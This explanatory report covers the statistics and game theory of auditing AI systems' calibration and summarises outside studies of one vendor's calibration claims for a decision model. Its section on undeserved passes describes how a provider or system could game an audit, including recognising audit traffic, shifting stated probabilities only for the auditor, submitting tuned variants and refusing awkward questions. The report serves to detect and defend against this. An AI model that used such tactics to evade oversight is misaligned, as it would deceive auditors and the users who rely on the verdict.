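Suppose an old version of a system gets 80% of questions right and the new one 83%. If each version answers its own fresh questions, the auditor needs about 2,630 per version to detect the difference with 80% power. If both answer the same questions, only those that exactly one version gets right count towards the difference. When the new version alone is right on 6% of questions and the old one alone on 3%, about 780 questions are enough, which is another reason to use anchor questions.

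Pairing can also save checking. For one question, the change in the signed gap is

(p_new − y_new) − (p_old − y_old)

If both versions give the same answer to a question, that answer is right or wrong for both, so the auditor can calculate the change in overconfidence from the stated probabilities alone. If the versions disagree on 100 of 1,000 questions, experts need to check only those 100 to establish how average overconfidence has changed. The auditor cannot use this shortcut to tell whether either version is calibrated. It also does not work for separate confidence groups, because an answer can move from one group to another.

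*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) combines paired questions, a model as judge and sequential testing in a method called SOLD, which decides whether accuracy has improved, worsened or stayed within a tolerance. Each question scores 1 if only the new version is right, −1 if only the old one is, and 0 otherwise. The judge predicts every score, and a person then checks one question at a time. Each check gives an estimate of the average change. To calculate it, SOLD subtracts the judge's prediction from the true score, divides the result by how likely the method was to pick that question relative to random choice, and adds the judge's average prediction for all the questions. Suppose that average is 0.02, and the method was twice as likely as random choice to pick a particular question. If the judge predicted 0.9 for that question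 and the true score is 0, the estimate is 0.02 + (0 − 0.9)/2 = −0.43. Single estimates are noisy, but they are right on average even if the judge is biased.

The standard design minimises variance by checking mainly the questions on which the judge is unsure. Zhou and colleagues found that this can increase the number of labels needed. If the method rarely picks questions on which the judge is confident, a single wrong prediction among them gets a very large weight, and the test has to build up evidence slowly to allow for it. In their simulations, the standard design needed *more* labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. SOLD checks each question with a probability at least proportional to how far the true score could fall below the prediction. It needed fewer labels than the other methods in simulations and on two sets of real model updates, and it keeps the chance of a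 wrong decision below the chosen limit no matter when checking stops. SOLD tests for changes in accuracy, so an auditor would have to adapt it for calibration.

### Related questions and many domains

These numbers all apply only if the answers are independent. If the auditor asks k questions about each drug and the outcomes for one drug have a correlation of r, the required number is multiplied by 1 + (k − 1)r. With ten questions per drug and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, and 315 checked answers become about 880. The auditor does better to ask about more drugs, with one question for each. In a sequential test, the auditor can average the multipliers for all questions about one drug and then multiply the averages across drugs. This keeps the 5% limit valid if the drugs are independent.

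Testing many groups produces false alarms even in a single round. With 80 groups and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, a perfectly calibrated system will fail in four groups on average. Dividing the 5% by 80 keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it raises the number of answers needed from 315 to about 700 per group, or 56,000 in total. In a sequential test, the same correction raises the threshold from 20 to 1,600. In the example with a true rate of 0.8, reaching that threshold takes about 166 answers instead of 68.

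Requiring a system to pass in every domain makes an undeserved pass less likely, but a calibrated system with an 80% chance of passing in each of eight domains has only a 17% chance of passing in all of them. To raise its chance of passing in all eight to 80% at a stated probability of 0.9, the auditor needs about 625 checked answers per domain instead of 380. Dropping the rule would be worse, because overall calibration is the weakest requirement an auditor can set, as *Bet on Features* (2026) shows for a related kind of forecast.

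Wang's estimate of the labels needed for small groups of users is too high. It gives 1.25 million labels to check calibration to within 0.02 for ten groups that each make up 5% of users, with an error rate of 5% and L = 1. The formula requires only 6,250 answers per group. One random sample of 125,000 answers would supply that for all ten groups, and sampling each group directly would take 62,500 in total.

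### How long a result lasts

Users' questions and the correct answers change even when the model version is pinned. Wang suggests that a result expires after δ/λ, where δ is the margin and λ is the fastest rate at which ECE might drift. For medical AI, a margin of 0.02 and a drift of 0.01 a month give two months. Wang's drift rates are illustrative, so an auditor has to estimate the actual rates from repeated rounds. The margin should be the tolerance minus the upper end of the confidence interval. If the tolerance is five points and the interval reaches three, the margin is two points, and at a drift of half a point a month the result would last four months.

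After an update, no such calculation is possible, because a new version can differ from the old one by any amount. The old verdict no longer applies, and the auditor restarts the sequential test from 1. But if the threshold is 20 every time, the chance of a false alarm is up to 5% for each version and up to 40% over ten versions. To limit the total, the auditor can use the weights in Farran's method to set a threshold of 20 × k × (k + 1) for the kth version, which is 40 for the first, 120 for the second and 240 for the third. The chance of ever raising a false alarm then stays below 5%, but an alarm requires more evidence with each new version.

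Between full rounds, a small stream of newly checked answers can reveal drift. Farran's monitor compares each new result with all earlier ones and raises an alarm if the pattern changes. A system that has always been overconfident to the same degree does not set it off, so the monitor cannot replace the audit. It can also miss a change that it does not detect early, because results from after the change gradually become part of the comparison. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) describes a monitor for credit-risk models that tracks only the calibration slope. This monitor takes each month's number of defaults as given, so a general rise in defaults does not trigger an alarm. Anyone using it to audit an AI system would need a second test for the intercept.

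## How a provider could pass without deserving to

Suppose it rains every second day. A forecaster who always states 50% is perfectly calibrated, while a better-informed one who states 10% before each dry day and 90% before each wet day is off by ten points every time. Because of examples like this, Foster and Vohra (2011) call calibration a weak criterion in *Calibration: Respice, Adspice, Prospice*. Economists have studied since the 1990s how an expert who knows nothing could exploit this weakness, and their results show which parts of an AI audit need protection.

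### Calibration without knowledge

Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can become calibrated whatever the weather does, provided she sees each outcome before making the next forecast and can choose her forecasts partly at random.

The forecaster needs randomness because an opponent who could predict her forecasts could make it rain after every forecast below 50% and keep it dry after all the others. Every value she stated would then be at least 50 points from the observed frequency.

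Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, gives a short proof that treats forecasting as a game against an imaginary rainmaker:

1. Suppose the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, including the odds of any dice the rainmaker rolls. She could work out each day's chance of rain and state it to the nearest 10%. She would state 70% only when the chance was between 65% and 75%.
2. Over many such days, the share with rain would be within 5 points of the average chance, so it would lie between 60% and 80%. Her error would be at most 10 points, and finer rounding would reduce it.
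3. She therefore has a good reply to every strategy the rainmaker might use. By the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, a player with a good reply to every strategy in a finite game also has one randomised strategy that does as well against all of them.

Hart measures the error as ECE, grouping forecasts by stated value. The forecaster needs at most N³ forecasts to bring the expected ECE down to 1/N, or 8,000 for an error of five percentage points. A tighter version of the proof lowers that limit to about 5,700.

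A provider can pass with a simpler strategy if the auditor checks only the average gap between forecasts and outcomes. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, describe a forecaster who states 100% whenever her past forecasts have been too low on average, 0% whenever they have been too high, and 50% when they match. Her overestimates and underestimates cancel, so her errors never add up to more than 50 percentage points in either direction. After 100 forecasts, the average gap is at most half a percentage point, although the forecasts are worthless.

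### Why a cleverer test doesn't help

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended the result from calibration to any test that gives a verdict after a fixed number of forecasts and rarely fails a forecaster who states the true chances. The proof uses the same kind of game. For any strategy nature might use, a forecaster who knew it would pass by stating the true chances, so one randomised strategy passes against all of them. Keeping the choice of test secret makes no difference, as Foster and Vohra explain in their survey, because a random choice among such tests is itself such a test.

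Olszewski and Sandroni showed that even unlimited data does not let a test reliably catch an ignorant forecaster if the test uses only the outcomes so far and the forecasts actually made. If such a test fails a truthful forecaster at most 5% of the time, an ignorant one can pass with a probability as close to 95% as she likes.

A tester can avoid this problem by giving up one of the assumptions behind it. She can demand the forecaster's whole theory in advance, including what the forecaster would say tomorrow if it rained today and if it did not. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) presents a test that an ignorant forecaster cannot be sure of passing. A tester can also accept that some truthful forecasters will fail. Requiring a Brier score better than the baseline has this effect, since nobody can beat the baseline on fair coin tosses.

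The theorems also do not establish how hard the winning strategy is to compute. Foster and Vohra's survey describes a test that is quick to run but that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, which nobody knows how to do efficiently on an ordinary computer.

### When the theorems apply to AI

A pinned version doesn't change during the test, so if the auditor starts a new conversation for every question, no outcome can influence a later answer, and the provider cannot use the strategies above. A pinned version also resembles a whole theory delivered in advance, because its reply to every possible question is fixed, apart from random variation, before the auditor chooses which ones to ask.

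The protection disappears for a system that makes daily forecasts and can search the web or remember earlier conversations. It can look up how its previous forecasts turned out, and its replies already vary at random, so it meets the conditions of Foster and Vohra's theorem.

A provider that sees each round's results and adjusts the next version also receives outcomes, though much more slowly. Four rounds a year are too few for a guarantee that takes thousands of adjustments. But one correction may be enough, because the guarantee covers an opponent who chooses outcomes to make the forecasts wrong, while an auditor's questions come from much the same population each time. If the medicine answers were eight points overconfident and the provider lowers their probabilities by eight points, users benefit.

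A provider could pass undeservedly if the auditor pools rounds. If one version's stated confidence is six points too high in spring and its successor's is six points too low in autumn, the average gap over the year is zero, though both versions would fail a five-point tolerance. This is the catch-up strategy applied to versions instead of forecasts, and the auditor can prevent it by judging each version only on its own answers.

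Most of the practical routes to an undeserved pass need no theorem:

| Route | Sign in the results | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The system states its average accuracy every time | Resolution is zero and AUROC is 0.5 | A proper score next to calibration, and comparison with a baseline or rival |
| The provider fits a correction to the audit's own questions | Good results on old questions, poor ones on fresh questions | Secret fresh questions |
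| The system refuses awkward questions | Coverage falls, often in one subject | Published coverage, and a fixed charge for each refusal |
| The provider submits a specially tuned version | Customers' version behaves differently | Purchase of the ordinary product, and publication of every attempt |
| The provider treats audit traffic differently | Replies depend on the account | Ordinary accounts that the provider cannot link to the auditor |

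### Stating the average

Version B, which stated 0.7 for every answer, had an ECE of only 0.02. A provider can unintentionally get the same result by recalibrating a confidence signal that contains almost no information.

*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) used the average token probability of each program the model CodeLlama wrote as the chance that the program would pass its tests. Platt scaling cut the Brier score from 0.459 to 0.248, but the scaled probabilities were barely better than always stating the pass rate, with a skill score of about 0.001. On another set of programming tasks, skill stayed near zero for all the models tested. An auditor who published only the fall in the Brier score would have credited the provider with useful probabilities.

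A rival system can be more useful to a tester than a baseline. The cross-calibration test in *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) groups cases by the forecasts that both forecasters gave. If one gives an event a 40% chance and the other gives it 30% on the same occasions, the event cannot happen at both rates, so with enough such occasions at least one of them fails.

Suppose systems X and Y rate the same 1,000 statements. X states 0.8 confidence in all of them. Y states 0.9 for 500, of which 450 are true, and 0.7 for the other 500, of which 350 are true. Each system is perfectly calibrated on its own. But X is ten points too low on the statements Y rates 0.9 and ten points too high on those Y rates 0.7, so X fails the joint test and Y passes.

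*Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) uses a test that multiplies together the probabilities each of two forecasters gave to what actually happened and picks the forecaster with the larger product. If one of them knows the true chances, the test identifies that forecaster within a fixed time, to any desired degree of certainty. Y's product would typically reach 20 times X's after about 90 statements.

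That condition matters because the test will also pick a winner from two ignorant forecasters. Feinberg and Stewart's stricter version usually fails all ignorant forecasters except one, provided they do not coordinate. Two products built on the same model could agree simply because they share it, so an auditor should choose a rival from a different developer.

The auditor must also collect both providers' probabilities before either sees the other's. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) shows that a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject but sees a rival's forecasts first can be sure of beating the rival's Brier score, in the long run, by the amount of the rival's miscalibration.

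### Correcting for the audit's own questions

Recalibration is legitimate if it also works on new questions. Platt scaling adjusts only two numbers, so a provider that fits it to 1,000 graded answers will learn something about the population of questions but very little about individual ones. A model trained on the questions, however, can memorise which ones it gets wrong. The code-generation study avoided overstating how well its corrections worked by dividing the answers into five parts and testing each part with a correction fitted to the other four. An auditor gets the same protection by using new questions.

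Comparing old (anchor) questions with fresh ones can miss modest differences in calibration. With 200 anchor questions and 1,000 fresh ones in a domain, and accuracy around 80%, the difference between the two calibration gaps must be about nine points for the auditor to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 1,000 anchors, it must still be about five points. A provider that gained three or four points from leaked anchors would probably escape notice, so the verdict should rest on the fresh questions.

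### Refusing awkward questions

Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and states 90% confidence every time. It gets 90% of 900 questions right and 40% of the other 100, for a total of 810 + 40 = 850, or 85%, so it is overconfident by five percentage points. If it declines to answer the 100 harder questions, it gets 810 of 900 right, which is exactly 90%, and is perfectly calibrated. It would also be perfectly calibrated if it answered those 100 questions and stated 40% confidence on them.

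| Treatment of the 100 questions | Coverage | Right among answered | ECE | Brier score of answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at 0.9 | 100% | 85% | 0.05 | 0.130 |
| Answers at 0.4 | 100% | 85% | 0 | 0.105 |
| Refuses | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.090 |

*Coverage* is the share of questions answered. A system that refuses the difficult questions gets a better Brier score than one that answers them with an honest 0.4, because the refused questions drop out of the average. The auditor can remove this advantage by scoring each refusal as 0.25. The refusing system's overall score is then (81 + 25)/1,000 = 0.106. An honest probability never has an expected score above 0.25, so under this rule no system can expect to gain by refusing.

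Users can also decide for themselves which answers to ignore. *GLiDE* (2026), a paper on a model built to return probabilities, calls this *deferral* and distinguishes it from *abstention*, where the model itself selects "I don't know". If a user defers every answer below a threshold τ, the coverage and the error rate among accepted answers (the *selective risk*) are

coverage(τ) = (answers with p ≥ τ)/(all questions)

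risk(τ) = (wrong answers with p ≥ τ)/(answers with p ≥ τ)

An auditor who has all the probabilities can calculate both for any threshold. In the example, no threshold separates the 100 difficult questions from the rest, since all 1,000 have the same stated probability. If the system still refuses exactly those 100, either it is using information that its stated probability does not reflect, or the provider has given it a list of topics to avoid.

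Declining to answer can be a genuine improvement. The firm that pays $5 for a review and loses $40 on an undetected error would have lost $2,400 on the 60 wrong answers among the 100. Sending all 100 questions to a reviewer costs $500. A patient with no pharmacist to ask loses 40 right answers but avoids 60 wrong ones, which may still be better for the patient if the questions are about doses.

The provider deserves the pass only if the system declines the same questions for customers as it does for the auditor, and the provider discloses how often this happens. A refusal rate of 10% may also conceal that the system declines a whole subject. If the 100 declined questions were all about children's doses, the provider could claim only that the system is calibrated for adults. The system could not pass at all under the medicines specification, which limits refusals to 5%.

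*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) recommends publishing accuracy together with abstention rates for each type of problem. Two models may both be right on 85% of the questions they answer, but if one declines 5% of 1,000 questions and the other declines 40%, the first gives about 808 right answers and the second gives 510.

Auditors should also exclude refusals from the calibration calculation. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) told 14 models to state a confidence of 0 whenever they gave no factual answer. Depending on the model, between 6.9% and 79.6% of refusals came with a confidence of exactly 0. In the other refusals, eleven of the models mostly stated 1, and two Claude models mostly stated 0.95 to 0.98, perhaps meaning that they were confident in the decision to decline. Scoring such a refusal as a wrong answer with 0.97 confidence would make a cautious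 model seem overconfident.

### Submitting a special version

The best-documented case in AI is Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks models by popularity. People compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some companies test several private variants and publish only the score they liked. Meta had 27 variants on the site shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Nothing guaranteed that the publicly ranked version was the one customers could use.

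Choosing the best score helps even when the variants are identical. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model and got scores of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. The difference is within the margin of error, so a second attempt can produce a higher score by chance. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. The size of the advantage from many attempts is less certain, since the paper gives a simulated gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised.

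A provider could turn a clear failure in a calibration audit into a probable pass by retaking the audit many times. If a faulty system has a 5% chance of passing one round and the provider tries 27 times, with new questions each time, the chance of at least one pass is 75%.

Singh and colleagues recommend that a ranking publish every result, allow no withdrawals, and limit each provider to perhaps three private variants at a time. An auditor can go further by refusing submissions and instead buying the product that customers buy. The auditor also registers each attempt before it begins. The provider may still use its own questions to choose among variants, as any careful developer would.

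### Recognising the auditor

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the full pollution controls only during the test. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving cars with portable measuring equipment on board. One Volkswagen model that had met the limit in the laboratory emitted 15 to 35 times that limit on the road. More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have revealed this, because the cars would have kept passing them.

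*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a more recent case. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had monitored the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for fraudulent advertisements in Meta's public ad library, then run those searches itself and deleted what it found. As a result, the library looked cleaner than the service was.

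Godinot and colleagues calculate how little a provider has to change to pass a fairness audit, which compares how often a system gives two groups of people a favourable result. Changing two answers is enough to hide a difference of one percentage point in 400 queries split equally between the groups. Calibration is even easier to fake. The system that stated 0.9 on 600 questions and got 480 right would need 30 more right answers to halve the gap between its confidence and its accuracy to five points. But the provider could remove the whole gap by subtracting ten points from every probability it sends to the auditor, without knowing any of the answers.

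A provider can recognize an audit from an account in the auditor's name or from 3,000 tidy questions in one week. The auditor should spread the questions over several ordinary accounts and the whole period, and write them as customers do. If the product displays a probability only on request, the request may reveal the test. But if the provider reacted only to the request, it would treat customers who ask for a probability the same way, so the results would still apply to them.

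The auditor can test for special treatment without grading any answers, by asking the same 200 questions through an account declared as the auditor's and an ordinary one, then comparing the stated probabilities. Both accounts must use the same product and settings. If the two probabilities for a question typically differ by 15 percentage points through random variation, 200 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of three points.

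When the provider has to know about the audit, Godinot and colleagues propose hiding which questions count. The provider answers a much larger set, and cryptography lets the auditor retrieve some of the answers without revealing which. A provider that wants to cheat then has to falsify far more answers, and the auditor is more likely to catch it with a few questions whose ordinary answers are already known. For calibration, hiding the selection achieves little by itself, because the provider can subtract ten points from every confidence it states, so the auditor has to rely on the known answers to detect the cheating. Godinot and colleagues developed the method for yes-or-no classifiers. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains a detector for dishonest replies, but also on small classifiers, with only five input variables.

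### Routes that stay open

A provider that cannot identify the auditor could give every customer more cautious probabilities during the audit and restore the old ones afterwards. Ordinary accounts would show the same probabilities as the auditor's, and tests that check which model is running can miss a change made only to the displayed number. The auditor can keep the dates secret and retest a short list of statements after publishing the verdict, but a provider that knows roughly when each round takes place will still have some opportunity to do this.

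Publishing the domains and weights in advance keeps the auditor honest, but it also lets the provider see where to concentrate. A system could become well calibrated on medicine doses and personal tax and remain overconfident about employment law. It would deserve its pass in the audited domains, but customers may assume that the pass covers other domains too. Adding an unannounced domain to each round would reveal some of this overconfidence, but would require checking another 1,000 or so answers.

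An auditor cannot buy an ordinary account for some products, such as a hospital system supplied only under contract, and the vendor knows who every customer is. The auditor's best option is to have several hospitals put the questions through their own accounts, if their contracts allow it. Otherwise the auditor depends on the vendor for access, which the vendor can use to put pressure on the auditor, and the vendor can apply more pressure if it also pays for the audit.

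## Outside tests of one vendor's calibration claim

On 14 September 2026 the start-up TypeSafe AI released Jev, a model that chooses between fixed options instead of writing text. Its founder announced in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) that "all answers are accompanied with calibrated probabilities and confidence scores". Within days, outside researchers began testing the claim without a common plan, through the same kind of interface that customers use.

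### What Jev returns and what the company claims

A customer sends Jev a text or a data record with one or more questions about it. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* describes three types of question. A Choice picks one option from a list, a Score places the text on a scale with described levels, and a Noul gives the probability that a statement is true. Choices and Scores come with a probability for every option and also with a "confidence", which is a different number. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, give the formula for K options when the chosen one has probability p:

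confidence = (Kp − 1)/(K − 1)

If the chosen option has a probability of 0.7, the confidence is 0.4 with two options and 0.6 with four. An auditor who mistook this confidence for the probability of being right would report that a perfectly calibrated model was underconfident.

Almeida credits a training method called reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions, which aims to produce honest probabilities on quick judgments, or "System One" tasks. He also explains "calibrated" as "higher confidence means higher accuracy". This is a weaker claim because it concerns only how the numbers rank the answers.

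TypeSafe's published evidence did not test calibration against outcomes. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026), a review of the first research on Jev and similar models, reports that TypeSafe gave no results on public benchmarks and compared Jev's decisions with the average answer of two leading language models. This comparison measures agreement, and two models can agree and both be wrong. If both state 0.9 confidence in answers that are right 80% of the time, a model that copies them exactly gets a perfect result but is overconfident by ten percentage points.

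The company does limit what it promises. Its documentation says Jev suits questions that a knowledgeable person could answer in a few seconds, and tells users to split up anything harder. It also lists known weak spots, including arithmetic, and says that English is Jev's primary language. The weaker claim, about ranking, has mostly held up. Deußer and colleagues found that Jev sorted bank customers' messages into 77 categories with 79.7% accuracy, and that the more confident half of its answers was 96.3% accurate. The company had published no calibration metrics when the first outside tests appeared. It is unclear whether it has published any since or replied to the tests.

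### Crash reports checked by people

The most careful test uses police accounts of road crashes in Texas. In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (Rafe and Das, 2026), Jev 1.13 answered 27 questions about each of 195,857 accounts, at a total cost of $30. Sixteen were yes-or-no questions, such as whether the account mentions a tired driver or phone use. Three coders with graduate training in transport safety read 400 of the accounts and answered some of the same questions from the same written criteria, without seeing Jev's probabilities. They judged what was written in the accounts, which may differ from what happened on the road.

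This produced 2,416 usable judgments. Rafe and Das dropped another 49 that were disputed or unclear, so the results apply to cases on which people agree. Few accounts get a probability near the middle of the scale, so they sampled more of those accounts and weighted the results to match the whole population. The weighting roughly halves the information in the sample.

Jev's average stated probability of "yes" was 4.8%, while the true share was 2.7%. The calibration slope was 1.63, so the probabilities were also too close to the middle of the scale. The expected calibration error was 0.023, only slightly lower than the 0.027 that a system would have had by answering every question with 0%. Texas police write about 560,000 usable accounts a year. Adding up Jev's probabilities to count how many mention a given factor would give about 27,000 for the average question, instead of 15,000.

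Rafe and Das fitted Platt scaling to half of the accounts and tested it on the other half, where it cut ECE 3.3-fold, to 0.007. Eleven of the 16 questions had enough "yes" answers to be recalibrated separately. This improved calibration on ten of them and slightly worsened it on the eleventh, which was about vehicle defects.

The choice of answer key also affected the results. Police forms have boxes for some of the same factors, which could have served as a free answer key, but officers often leave out of the boxes things they mention in the written account. For unbelted occupants, Jev's ECE was 0.012 against the boxes and 0.027 against the coders.

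Rafe and Das put the same questions to two language models. In the table, precision is the share of "yes" answers that were right, and recall is the share of true cases that the model found.

| | Jev 1.13 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.0231 | 0.0282 | 0.0027 |
| Calibration slope | 1.63 | 2.55 | 0.98 |
| Brier score | 0.0045 | 0.0025 | 0.0056 |
| Precision | 90.2% | 95.9% | 97.0% |
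| Recall | 91.5% | 97.6% | 81.4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was by far the best calibrated of the three but had the worst Brier score, because it missed almost a fifth of the true cases. Claude Fable 5.1 had the worst ECE and the best Brier score. A buyer using only one of these measures could pick either model, depending on the measure. The test conditions were not equal, because the two language models wrote their probabilities as text, could reason first and saw 20 accounts at a time.

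### What two decimals can't express

Jev returns probabilities rounded to two decimal places. In 2.4 million yes-or-no answers about the crash accounts, it never returned 0, so its lowest value was 0.01. This puts a floor under its calibration error for rare events. Let δ be the smallest positive value a system can state, w₀ the share of cases for which it states exactly 0, and ρ the base rate. Every other case gets at least δ, so the average stated probability is at least δ(1 − w₀). In a calibrated system that average equals ρ. If ρ is lower than δ(1 − w₀), the system cannot be calibrated, and

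ECE ≥ δ(1 − w₀) − ρ

The police forms record phone use in 0.43% of crashes. Measured against those forms, Jev's ECE for phone use is at least 0.01 − 0.0043 = 0.0057, however well it ranks the accounts. The coders' answers imply that about 0.2% of accounts mention pregnancy, but Jev's average was 1.2%, and four fifths of that came from accounts that Jev put at 0.01. A user can correct the average by replacing 0.01 with the observed rate for such accounts, but no correction can recover differences between accounts that were rounded to the same value.

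*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) shows that Jev returns zeros when it chooses among several options. On a set of posts that people had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, Jev gave the correct label a probability of 0 in about 7% of cases. Rounding cannot explain this, because at most two of the three options can get 0 and each of those should have a true chance below 0.5%. The correct label should therefore get 0 in at most 1% of cases.

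Auditors should therefore record how finely a system rounds its stated confidence before they choose their measures, and for rare events they should report the floor next to the ECE.

### Different questions, different verdicts

The table shows how much Jev's ECE depends on the questions and on how researchers combine them.

| Study | Questions | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Iqbal and colleagues | Requests to a virtual assistant | 0.007 |
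| Rafe and Das | Yes-or-no questions about crash accounts | 0.023 |
| Deußer and colleagues | 279,925 multiple-option answers, pooled | 0.028 |
| Deußer and colleagues | 33 public datasets, weighted equally | 0.074 |
| Iqbal and colleagues | Financial news sentiment | 0.095 |
| Iqbal and colleagues | Hate speech | 0.279 |

In the broadest of these tests, Deußer and colleagues sent Jev 346,009 requests from 37 public datasets in just over five hours, for less than $10. They wrote one template per dataset, tried it on 20 examples and froze it. They also gave the same requests to two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Google's much smaller Gemma-4-E4B, and read off the probability of each option directly. Over the 33 datasets with a suitable question, the average ECE was 0.074 for Jev, 0.075 for Qwen and 0.184 for Gemma. Jev was thus about as well calibrated as Qwen, an ordinary language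 model that anyone can download.

Jev's errors differed by type of question. With several options to choose from, it was overconfident on 20 of 22 datasets, mostly where its accuracy was low. Some of that error may come from faulty answer keys, since the dataset with the highest ECE takes its emotion labels from hashtags. On eight datasets with a single yes-or-no question, the average stated probability of "yes" was 46.5% and the true share was 51.8%. On questions about many categories at once, most of them rare, the average stated probability was 20.9% and the true share was 4.1%. Jev answers each question in isolation, without information on how common a category is in a customer's data, so it is not surprising that it overstates the probability of rare ones. The results on the crash accounts fit the same pattern.

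Tang and Zheng describe a study by Ruoqi Guo and colleagues in which this problem barely showed in the headline figure. Guo and colleagues used Jev to detect misbehaviour by other AI models. Jev's ECE was 0.047 across all their benchmarks pooled together, but the median for a single benchmark was 0.168, because the average stated probability differed from each benchmark's base rate. A customer has one kind of data, so the larger figure better indicates the error that customer would see.

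Two teams tested version 1.13.0 on the same 970 sentences of financial news and got different results. Deußer and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.138 and Iqbal and colleagues measured 0.095, both using 15 groups. When Iqbal and colleagues repeated identical requests on 500 of these sentences, ECE changed by at most 0.006. The gap between the teams is about seven times as large, probably because they worded the question and described the options differently.

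Iqbal and colleagues also tested what happens when the mix of cases changes. They resampled five datasets to imitate 50 other mixes and compared Jev with DeBERTa, an older language model they had trained on each task. After they corrected for the number of tests, Jev's ECE grew significantly more than DeBERTa's on only one dataset, financial news, where the difference was 1.7 points. Over 2,000 simulated mixes, the average difference was at most one point on every dataset. Those simulations changed only the proportions of cases, but in practice the texts may change too.

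Jev's larger problem was the error it had before any change. It gave a probability of at least 0.9 to 45.5% of the hate-speech posts and was right on only 67.4% of those. On the resampled posts, a correction that needed no labelled examples lowered its ECE from 0.271 to 0.254, while one fitted to labelled examples lowered it to 0.071.

### Comparisons with other models

Whether Jev is better calibrated than its rivals depends largely on how researchers obtain the rivals' probabilities. *JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) repeated seven published political science studies that had compared language models with human coders or experts. It tested Jev 1.13, OpenAI's inexpensive GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-27B on tasks that included classifying tweets and terrorist attacks and judging which of two survey answers shows more knowledge of economics.

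On all eight tasks that involved reading a text and had a fixed set of human labels, Jev had a lower ECE than Luna when the researchers asked each question once and used Luna's token probabilities. Those probabilities tend to be extreme. When the models judged which of two parties was further to the right, 74% of Luna's were below 0.01 or above 0.99, compared with 18% of Jev's. But Jev's advantage disappeared on the survey answers once Denney and DiGiuseppe averaged over both orders of presentation. On terrorist attacks, where Luna wrote out its probabilities, it was better calibrated than Jev. Qwen was better calibrated than Jev on the four tasks that compared pairs of texts, and Jev was better on three of the four that assigned labels.

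*General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports an ECE of 0.053 for Jev on 10,938 questions and 0.170 for Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning, which seems to contradict the tie between Jev and Qwen that Deußer and colleagues found. The two teams used different questions, and Duan and colleagues had Qwen generate a reply, while Deußer and colleagues read its option probabilities directly. Neither result is wrong, but a vendor could quote one and a critic the other. Duan and colleagues also have a stake in the ranking, because the lowest ECE in their table, 0.015, belongs to their own rival model.

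### The first 28 papers and a checklist

Tang and Zheng read 28 papers that researchers had posted by 24 September, nine days after the launch date they give. Twenty-two of the papers evaluate Jev itself, and the rest mostly build or test models with the same kind of interface. Seventeen papers used the probabilities as calibrated or described them that way, and 13 of those measured calibration. Tang and Zheng could not classify one other paper. Twelve of the 27 papers that evaluated a model gave neither a confidence interval nor a significance test for their main results, and at least seven made choices about design, metrics or thresholds after seeing results.

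Tang and Zheng derived a 14-item checklist from these weaknesses. The last column shows how many papers complied with each item, counting only the papers to which it applied and whose text was clear enough to judge. They did not score five of the items.

| What to report | Papers that complied |
|---|---|
| A comparison with an ordinary language model's option probabilities | 5 of 26 |
| A cheap text-generating model as an alternative first stage, if doubtful cases go to a stronger model | 1 of 5 |
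| A model trained for the task, if there are enough labelled examples | 7 of 13 |
| The spread between models, to show whether the test is too easy | Not scored |
| Whether single decisions survive repeated, reordered or reworded requests | 17 of 26 |
| Whether decisions survive a change in the options' names | 1 of 27 |
| Where the data and labels come from, and whether they predate the model | Not scored |
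| Exact version and date | Not scored |
| Confidence intervals or significance tests | 15 of 27 |
| Choices made after seeing test data | Not scored |
| Measured calibration, if the paper relies on it | 13 of 17 |
| Accuracy among the most confident answers, by task | Not scored |
| Confidence thresholds set on separate data | 7 of 7 |
| Response times with and without stored results | 3 of 20 |

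The item on option names comes from a test in which researchers swapped the names "yes" and "no" but left each option's written definition in place. Jev's AUROC fell from 0.815 to 0.581, so Jev must often have followed the name instead of the definition. An auditor who used only sensible names would miss this fault, and a customer could trigger it by accident.

The checklist would make separate studies easier to compare, but a study that met every item would still not be an audit, because the checklist does not require a set of questions that matches a customer's use, a tolerance fixed in advance or a date for the next test.

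### From version 1.13 to version 1.14

All the early studies that name a version used 1.13. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, compared it with 1.14 on 1,700 graduate-level and law exam questions. They asked each question with its options in the original order, in reverse and in six random orders.

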